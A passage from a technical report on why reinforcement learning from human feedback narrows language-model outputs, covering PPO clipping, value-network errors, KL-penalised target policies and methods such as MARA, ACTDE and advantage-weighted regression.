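These gains are large, and both methods used a KL penalty. However, three things limit the method's use in RLHF. First, it needs a way to identify when two responses are the same outcome. If every response in a group is different, all the estimated probabilities are equal, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. Second, the result depends on the zero point of the rewards, which is arbitrary in a reward model. Adding 5 to both rewards in the wedding example moves the proportional split from 67:33 to 52:48. Third, Sinha and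 colleagues say that the method does not apply directly to PPO with a value network. The results are also sensitive to settings. On the causal graphs, with the floor at 0.2, coverage was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

### Clipping favours tokens that are already likely

PPO's clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* gives the standard example, with a clip range of 0.2 and a positive advantage. The gradient for a token at 0.01 stops once its probability reaches 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never stops the gradient. The same is true for any token above 0.83. In the wedding example, the clip would limit the probability of "wedding" to about 0.6 in the first batch, but would place no upper limit on it once it had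 passed 0.83.

The *DAPO* training runs fit this account, since the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. A change called Clip-Higher raises the upper range to 0.28. It leaves the lower range at 0.2, because widening that too would let the algorithm push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. Adding Clip-Higher raised the score on a mathematics competition from 36 to 38, and entropy also rose.

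In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of clipping from the effect of the reward by training models on random rewards, which carry no information about the responses. With both clipping ranges at 0.2, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Clipping on the upper side lowers entropy because it limits how much the probability of rare tokens can rise. Clipping on the lower side raises entropy because it limits how much that probability can fall. The upper side had the larger effect.

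The proof depends on token distributions being sharply peaked, as they are in trained language models. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of the states visited at the start of training, and in 92% after 360 steps. A randomly initialized model, whose distributions are nearly uniform, showed no such bias.

Park and colleagues tested this more directly, using real rewards. They copied a partly trained model and its optimiser state, then changed only the clipping in the next update, one of thousands in a training run. In that single update, turning on the upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and turning on the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006.

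Full training runs on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters show how this affects performance. Scores are averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

| Clipping | Solved in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, range 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper clip | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower clip | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper clip helped the model find more solutions with little change in its average accuracy. But with real rewards, entropy fell even without the upper clip, so clipping only partly explains why PPO moves probability onto a few outputs.

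Clipping also protects against collapse, because it limits how much one batch can change the policy. Petrenko and colleagues found that PPO's repeated steps on the same batch speed up the loss of entropy. They also proved that one round of updates cannot reduce the entropy at a given state by more than the lower clip range, usually 20%, as long as every token stays within the clip range. This guarantee is weak over a whole run, because ten rounds at the limit would remove 89% of the entropy and clipping does not strictly keep tokens within the range.

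Numerical precision can skew the clip further. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the importance ratio, and Petrenko and colleagues proved that this makes the ratio too high on average. Favoured tokens then reach the upper limit too early, and disfavoured ones reach the lower limit too late. The effect is similar to setting a wider clip range below 1 than above it, the reverse of Clip-Higher. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the problem, so precision is worth checking before changing the algorithm in response to a fall in entropy.

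Researchers disagree about how well Clip-Higher works. Petrenko and colleagues report that the *DAPO* settings kept entropy stable throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of a series of training runs, reports that Clip-Higher clearly delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. *POPE* (2026) reports that entropy instead exploded on hard problems. It attributes this to a few gradient steps on a rare successful response, which take probability away from the usual tokens without moving it onto the rare ones, and so flatten the distribution a little more each time. The right clipping range therefore depends on the difficulty of the prompts, and logging entropy after changing it would show either a collapse or an explosion.

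### Errors in the value network

In the wedding example, suppose the value network predicts 0.4 when the true value is 0.75. Both completions then appear better than expected, with advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, so the algorithm reinforces whichever one it samples. Over many samples the error cancels out because it is the same for both completions, but in a small batch a chance run of "party" would raise the probability of the worse completion.

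The error is more serious in long responses, because it can vary systematically with a token's position. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied PPO on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Accuracy fell as soon as training started, and responses became much shorter. The checker scored only the final answer and did not reward short responses, so the researchers examined the advantages and found them too high for early tokens.

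They traced this to the common practice of initializing the value network from the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it is used as a value network, its predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer. GAE treats each rise as an unexpected improvement and adds up the rises that follow a token. If the prediction rose by 0.001 per token, then with κ = 0.95 an early token would get a spurious advantage of about 0.02, while the last few tokens would get far less. This pattern pushed the policy towards shorter responses.

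The network also learns slowly from a reward that arrives only at the end. When GAE with κ = 0.95 supplies the training targets, the final reward's contribution shrinks by 5% for each token of distance from the end. At 100 tokens from the end, 0.6% of the reward remains, and at 1,000 tokens, practically none does.

Yuan and colleagues trained the value network on responses from a fixed policy before PPO began, and used κ = 1 for the value network's targets while keeping κ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They compared the results of these changes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

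| Algorithm | AIME accuracy | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| PPO with a pre-trained value network | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| GRPO, which has no value network | 35.8% | 63.0% |

The corrected PPO did better than GRPO, which weakens the usual case for dropping the value network. The network helped when it was initialized well, but a bad initialization did great damage. Pre-training it for longer did not always help: at an early comparison point, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pre-training, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150.

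The experiments used an exact checker and no KL penalty. They showed a collapse in response length but did not measure the variety of responses. In ordinary RLHF with responses of a few hundred tokens, the same biases should exist but do less harm, because less error can build up.

### Responses that drop out of the sample

The exact gradient in the wedding example accounts for both completions, but a real training run updates only on the responses it samples. Once the probability of "party" has fallen to 1%, a batch of 16 responses has an 85% chance of containing no "party". At 0.1%, the chance is 98%. If an early error in the reward model or value network made "party" look worse than it was, later batches will contain few samples that could reveal the error.

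With GRPO, a group with identical rewards produces no gradient, because every advantage is zero. *DAPO* reports that this happens on a growing share of prompts as the model learns to answer them correctly every time. The method therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. This saves computation, but it cannot restore responses that the policy no longer produces, and it skips prompts for which the policy always gives the same response.

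A good response that was rare from the start has the same problem. Turner adds a third completion to the example, "We had a party at Chuck E. Cheese", with a reward of 2. This would be the best response by a wide margin, but the policy may never sample it. The algorithm also lowers the probability of "party" whenever it scores lower than "wedding", which makes every completion that begins with "party" less likely, including this one.

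### Entropy and reward during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, looked for a consistent relationship between the entropy a policy loses and the accuracy it gains. They trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their accuracy gain in the first 200 steps. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90%.

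Validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. With made-up values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1, 48% at 0.2 and 50% at zero. The fit was good enough to make forecasts. For Qwen models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

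To explain why entropy falls, Cui and colleagues derive an approximation for the change in one step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the more likely options also have higher advantages. From step 1 to step 2 of the wedding example, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.155, and it actually falls by 0.171. If "wedding" had started at 27%, the first updates would have raised entropy, because the better completion would have been the less likely one.

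Trained language models are usually in the first situation because their most likely answers tend to be right, especially on easy prompts. In the experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training. A few tokens accounted for much of it. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

Cui and colleagues therefore restrained only those tokens. One method, Clip-Cov, removes the gradient for a small random selection of high-covariance tokens. The other, KL-Cov, penalises their divergence from the sampling policy. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

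| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Simpler remedies did worse. An entropy bonus had little effect at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, held entropy steady at 0.005 but did not beat the other baselines, and made entropy explode at 0.01. A KL penalty against a fixed reference policy also stabilised entropy, but accuracy dropped.

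The fitted curve is best read as describing runs without entropy control, because the gains from KL-Cov show that the ceiling is not a fixed property of the model. The runs had no KL penalty, used GRPO and similar algorithms rather than PPO with a value network, and took their rewards from checkers. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models and with off-policy data.

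A good fit also doesn't show that losing entropy stops the improvement. Park and colleagues found that entropy was strongly related to success within 32 attempts but had no clear relation to average accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with low entropy throughout performed worse, but a drop in the last few steps made little difference. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links entropy collapse to another problem, poor calibration, where the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

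### An advantage that runs out

Turner's diagnosis of the wedding example blames the advantage itself. PPO subtracts the value of the state, and that value changes as the policy changes. The same reward for "wedding" can therefore count as good news again and again. Turner proposed subtracting the predicted value of the action actually taken:

$$A^{*}(s,a) = r + V(s') - Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The post calls this action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE). Once $Q$ predicts the reward for "wedding" correctly, further samples of "wedding" have no effect.

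The post compares the two in a simplified setting. All value estimates start at zero. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the sampled completion and sets the relevant value estimate to the latest reward.

| Episode | Completion | Usual advantage | P(wedding) | ACTDE | P(wedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
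| 3 | party | 0.0 | 0.82 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.0 | 0.62 |

With the usual advantage, every switch between completions adds another 0.5 to the log-odds, while with ACTDE each completion's logit rises by its reward and then stops changing. The result is a softmax over rewards, with probabilities proportional to the initial ones times $e^{r}$, which is also the best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 1. Rewards of 10 for "pizza" and 11 for "cookies" give probabilities of 27% and 73%, whereas the usual advantage would end at 0% and 100%.

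The stopping point depends on the initial value estimates and how far each update moves them. If each estimate moves halfway to the latest reward, the successive errors add up to twice the reward, and the split between "wedding" and "party" becomes 73:27 instead of 62:38. If $Q$ is already accurate when training begins, ACTDE is zero and the policy learns nothing. Pre-training the value network, which made PPO work in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, would therefore stop this method from working.

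Einhorn tested ACTDE on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A three-layer transformer with two tokens, one for each choice, played against its own previous move. The rewards made alternating between the two choices the best strategy, and PPO learned to alternate almost immediately. Over ten trials, ACTDE did not consistently settle on a single strategy. It tended to alternate at first and then drift slowly towards a mixture. It was unclear whether ACTDE was heading for the softmax over returns or for a uniform policy, which would have avoided collapse by losing what the model had learned. A trial with different rewards made the uniform policy seem more likely.

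The results also changed with implementation details such as normalising the advantages. A planned comparison on pre-trained language models produced no useful results because the models failed to learn the test game, a text adventure. The experiments therefore provide evidence that ACTDE avoids collapse in a toy problem, but little evidence about whether it trains a useful language model.

A commenter on the post blamed the learning rate, arguing that the true advantage does not oscillate and that the estimate does so only because the example keeps replacing the old value with the latest reward. The commenter saw too little exploration as the underlying problem. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in the example.

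The commenter is right that collapse does not require oscillation. In this section's first table, the policy collapses even with exact advantages instead of estimates. The table is also evidence against the commenter's remedy, because the log-odds still grow without limit when the value estimate is perfect or both rewards are fully known. The remaining cause is that the objective's optimum is a deterministic policy. ACTDE works in the toy case because it stops short of that optimum.

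Another commenter questioned whether a policy should settle on a mixture of actions, since nobody wants it to keep some probability on a terrible one. With rewards of 10 for saving a life and −10 for murder, the softmax still gives murder a probability of about two in a billion. Whether a mixture is acceptable therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, which has to reflect how much worse the bad option is.

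Turner later became less confident that this analysis explains the behaviour of deployed models. In a footnote to the post, Turner writes that the analysis still holds under its assumptions, but that later evidence suggests RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than Turner had thought. This is consistent with the measurements by Karouzos and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity.

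## Choosing the policy that training should converge to

In the wedding example, ACTDE stops with "wedding" at 62%, which is also the optimal probability under a KL penalty with λ = 1. Every KL-penalised objective has an optimal policy, called the target policy, which is determined by the rewards, the reference policy and λ, not by the training algorithm. If the target policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, a better optimiser will only reach that policy sooner, so it is worth working out the target before a run starts.

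### Deriving the target policy

For a single prompt, let $y$ range over whole responses. The objective is the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Because $r(y) = \lambda \log e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}.$$

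The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, the normaliser $Z$, turns it into the target policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$, even when the model cannot represent $\pi^*$.

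Adding a constant to every reward changes $Z$ but not the target, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point does no harm here, although it did with inverse probability scaling. The scale of the rewards does matter, because multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the rewards.

### What λ does to the odds

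In the wedding example, the initial policy is the reference and gives each completion a probability of 0.5. The odds of "wedding" against "party" in the target are then $e^{0.5/\lambda}$.

| λ | Odds | P(wedding) | Mean reward | Entropy | KL from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62.2% | 0.811 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 0.438 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.997 | 0.040 | 0.653 |
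| 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ | practically 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.693 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that a policy trained this way "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", because every response with nonzero probability under the reference policy also has nonzero probability under the target. This rules out exact determinism, but the policy can still be nearly deterministic. At λ = 0.01, "party" would appear about once in 5 × 10²¹ samples, which is too rare for any training run to sample it.

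If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the target policy favors the higher-reward one by 99 to 1 once the reward gap reaches 4.6λ. At λ = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used in their PPO experiment, this gap is 0.23. If the reward model's scores enter the objective unscaled, a gap of 0.23 means that 56% of people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response, so the target turns a slight preference into near-certainty. Kirk and colleagues also found that a higher λ gave less diversity, the opposite of what the formula suggests, so a real run may end up some way from its target.

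### Responses with equal or nearly equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare pairs of responses under the target policy. The normaliser cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\lambda}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues describe λ = 0.001 as a common setting. At this value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy but differ in reward by 0.1, the higher-reward response becomes $e^{100}$ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

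When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and λ drops out. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy, it is also 15 times as likely under the target policy, and lowering λ does not change this ratio.

If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there is one value of λ at which the two responses are equally likely:

$$\lambda = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

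GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes. A common outcome had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched from the common outcome to the rarer, higher-reward one between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

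The title's claim that the objective is designed to collapse fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. With unequal rewards and a weak penalty, the target is far narrower than the initial policy, but with equal rewards it exactly preserves the initial policy's split among good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a policy diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability, which requires more variety than the initial policy had. The unequal case matters more for RLHF because a learned reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, and a small λ turns its arbitrary preferences into very large probability ratios.

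### MARA: changing the reward to broaden the target

Since the formula gives the condition for two responses to be equally likely, one can adjust the rewards until it holds. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor $z$, the good response in the batch with the highest probability under the reference policy. Every other good response then gets the reward

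$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \lambda \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

while responses below the threshold keep their own. Suppose the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 30% and 2%, both earn a reward of 1, and λ is 0.1. MARA raises the rarer answer's reward to 1.27, and the target gives the two equal probability.

In a first test on a language model, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the initial model already favoured. In many of the MARA runs, it learned to give both about equally often.

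The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory predicts. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target policy preserves the initial ratio of their probabilities, and "2" should have survived. Something other than the target must have removed it, and sampling noise is a likely cause.

A second test was closer to RLHF because it used open-ended chat prompts and a learned reward model. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. A different reward model then scored ten responses to each test prompt. RLOO, one of the baselines, resembles GRPO but compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses in its group.

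| Method | Training reward | Separate reward model | Variety of wording (EAD) | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

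The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward model and 0.25 for distinct answers, so MARA's lead on both with the usual penalty could be due to chance. The lead with a forward penalty is about twice its standard error. Variety of meaning did not improve, so the evidence that MARA broadens a chat model's responses is encouraging but weak.

MARA also carries a risk when the reward is learned. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with the usual penalty, MARA is equivalent to replacing a good response's reference probability with the anchor's. This weakens the KL penalty on high-scoring responses, which is where over-optimisation causes harm. If the reward model overrated a strange response, that response would get a bonus for being improbable under the reference policy. The risk is much smaller with an exact checker.

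### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Checkers usually give a reward of 1 or 0. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, without a penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same expected reward, whether it repeats a single correct answer or produces thousands. A KL penalty distinguishes between these policies by favoring those closer to the initial policy. As λ approaches zero, the target approaches the initial policy restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This is the closest policy to the initial one that is always correct.

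If the initial policy is correct with probability $A$, the target is correct with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\lambda}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\lambda}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\lambda} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

The second form lets one choose a success rate and calculate λ. For a target of 90%, λ should be 0.23 if the initial policy succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.46 if it succeeds 50% of the time. Dymetman argues that $\mu$ is the better quantity to set, because the same λ gives different target success rates for different models. The target also varies by prompt. At λ = 0.23, a prompt with an initial success rate of 1% has a target of about 45%, and one that starts at 50% has a target of about 99%.

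The formula also implies that the closest fully correct policy has a KL divergence of $-\log A$ from the initial policy, or 2.3 nats when $A$ is 0.1. If the trained policy's KL divergence on such a prompt is well above that, the extra divergence was not needed for correctness.

Lowering λ raises the probability of every correct response under this target by the same factor, up to $1/A$, so success within many attempts should improve. *SAGE* (2026) reviews methods that weaken or remove the KL penalty and notes that they can improve this success rate, but often with unstable training, reward hacking or lower accuracy at the first attempt. When a run with an exact checker loses solutions that the initial policy could find, the cause is how training approached the target.

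### Whether reverse KL is to blame

The penalised objective minimises $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is called reverse KL; forward KL swaps the two arguments. Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, and illustrate this by fitting one bell curve (the policy) to a target distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because reverse KL is large when the policy puts probability where the target has little. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks, because forward KL is large when the policy gives little probability to something the target makes likely.

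GX-Chen and colleagues object that the illustration depends on a curve too simple to fit both peaks. When they fitted a distribution with a separate probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, adds that in reinforcement learning the choice of penalty changes the target as well as the divergence. If the penalty is $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the best policy is

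$$\pi(y) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards still leave the reference ratio unchanged, and a small λ still concentrates the policy on the highest reward. The gradient is not that of a forward KL towards any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition has no firm basis here.

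They conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction, but in the wedding example the direction also matters a lot. With the forward penalty, "party" keeps a 38% share at λ = 1, 9% at λ = 0.1 and 1% at λ = 0.01, where the usual penalty leaves practically nothing. The share of "party" under the forward penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to λ instead of exponentially.

Dymetman's analysis partly restores the textbook intuition, because a language model may be unable to represent its target. Of any two policies, the one with the higher success rate has the higher penalised objective once λ is small enough, however lopsided it is. In one example with three correct outcomes and two incorrect ones, the first policy is 93% correct and nearly matches the ideal mixture. The second is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on one outcome, and it scores higher than the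 first when λ is below about 0.064. The ideal mixture would score higher than both, but a model that cannot represent it will move towards the best-scoring policy it can represent, and any language model can easily repeat one memorised answer.

Dymetman shows the effect with a toy model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine sequences correct. The model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first. At λ = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At λ = 0.1, it put 97% on one of those three.

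Minimising forward KL to the ideal mixture kept the toy model diverse, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, compared with 35% before training, so this policy is undesirable too. Large language models are far more flexible than the toy model, so it is unclear how much their limits contribute to collapse. Giving the toy model enough memory to represent the target did not fully solve the problem, because gradient ascent at a small λ still ran into a nearly deterministic policy on the way. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, which supports lowering λ in stages.

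Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that reverse KL is the root cause of mode collapse. They treat GRPO as reward maximisation with an entropy bonus whose weight has shrunk to zero, and claim that reverse KL then makes the policy converge to the first good solution it finds. But in that limit the target distribution contains only the best response (or several, if they tie), and forward KL to a single response has the same optimum. The argument therefore does not separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of the target.

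Li and colleagues' algorithm, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a term to GRPO's loss that penalizes the squared difference between the policy's shares and target shares within each group of sampled responses. The target shares are proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, with the temperature $\alpha$ near 1. They motivate the term as forward KL but use the squared difference for stability. They also compute the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, which makes the target much sharper than it looks. If two responses of 400 tokens differ in reward by 0.1, a perfect match at $\alpha = 1$ makes the better one $e^{40}$ times as likely.

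On visual puzzles such as finding short routes, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DMPO produced solutions 43.1% as good as a reference solver's, against 38.4% with GRPO. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The matching term without GRPO's loss scored 38.5% on the puzzles, so the gain came from combining the two. Li and colleagues inferred collapse from low solution quality without measuring variety directly, and entropy was lower under DMPO than under GRPO, so the results support the method better than the diagnosis. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also blame the focus on reverse KL. This report covers experiments with other penalties later, with the methods for limiting distance.

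### Measuring from the initial policy or from the previous one

All the targets so far depend on the reference policy. If the reference is the initial policy, the target stays fixed throughout training. Many algorithms instead penalize deviation from the sampling policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) does this for training on responses from older checkpoints. The method needs no separate reference model because the sampling policy's probabilities are already recorded. The target has the same form, with the sampling policy replacing the initial one, and later sections describe losses that fit it.

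The difference appears when the process repeats. If each round reaches its target and the next round starts from there, every round multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\lambda}$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\lambda},$$

which is the target of a single round from the initial policy with coefficient $\lambda/k$. In the wedding example at λ = 1, the probability of "wedding" is 62.2% after one round, 73.1% after two, 92.4% after five and 99.3% after ten. Ten cautious rounds therefore end exactly where one round at λ = 0.1 does, and further rounds approach 100%.

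This would not show up in a log of each round's divergence from the previous policy. No round moves the policy more than 0.030 nats, and the ten divergences add up to 0.12 nats, but the final policy is 0.65 nats from the initial one.

The equivalence is exact for whole responses. Zhang notes that the product of token-level targets set from advantages generally does not equal the whole-response target, so the arithmetic is only a guide for token-level methods.

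Using both penalties keeps each step small and fixes the policy that training converges to. Suppose each round subtracts $\lambda_1$ times the divergence from the initial policy and $\lambda_2$ times the divergence from the previous round's policy. The policy then converges to the target for $\lambda_1$ alone, and $\lambda_2$ affects only how fast it converges. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, "wedding" reaches 72.8% after ten rounds and levels off at 73.1%. This resembles PPO's combination of a KL penalty with clipping.

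Practitioners sometimes deliberately change the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long runs in which validation scores suddenly dropped, or progress stalled while the KL divergence spiked. Resetting both the reference policy and the optimiser's state restored stability, but it is unclear which reset helped because both were done at once. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in a new language. Performance dropped substantially without the reset and the KL penalty. The policy was supposed to move away from its starting point in that case, and a fixed reference would have limited how far it could move.

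*What Broke & Why* gives the opposite advice for runs that should preserve the original model's abilities. It describes a failure in which the reward and the divergence from the fixed reference both keep rising while scores on held-out tasks fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and raising λ or stopping earlier, because a refreshed reference no longer ties the policy to the original model. Resetting the reference drops the logged divergence to zero without moving the policy closer to its starting point, so anyone who does this should also keep logging the distance from the initial policy.

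A moving reference also lets sampling errors build up. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) proves that an ideal update leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged, but a real update uses a finite sample. If two correct answers each have a probability of 50% and one comes up more often in a batch, the policy shifts towards it, and the next round starts from the shifted policy. The errors average to zero, but under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, expected entropy still falls. Huang and colleagues saw the same fall when they gave every response a reward of −1, which should have pushed down common responses the most. This kind of drift could explain why "2" disappeared in the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues.

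Their remedy, conditional KL, penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses. For each correct response in a group, it takes the log-ratio to a fixed reference and subtracts the average over the correct ones. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.7, so the first response's reward falls by 0.5λ and the last one's rises by 0.6λ. The policy can therefore raise the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor without penalty.

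In GRPO runs on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct responses as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher over 20 passes through the data. The method needs a clear distinction between correct and incorrect responses, which a checker provides but a reward model does not.

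## Token-level losses built on estimated advantages

Choosing a target policy leaves open how to fit the model to it. For a token-level loss, the target at each state has the same form as before, with the token's advantage in place of the response's reward:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage under the sampling policy, and $Z(s)$ is the normaliser for that state. Zhang sorts earlier algorithms by how they fit a target of this kind. Some maximise the penalised objective, which means weighting each sample by its importance ratio. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) maximises the likelihood of the sampled tokens, with a larger weight on the better ones. Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) regresses the model's log-probabilities on the values given by the target. All three would arrive at the same policy with unlimited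 data and a model flexible enough to match the target, but they behave quite differently with a few samples and a few gradient steps.

### AWR: likelihood with exponential weights

AWR comes from simulated robot control. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) set out to build a reinforcement learning algorithm entirely from supervised learning steps. Each round fits a value network to the observed returns, then fits the policy to actions already taken, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. Reward-weighted regression, an algorithm from 2007, based the weights on total reward instead of advantage.

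The derivation starts from the forward KL divergence between the target and the model:

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z(s)}\sum_a \pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + C(s),$$

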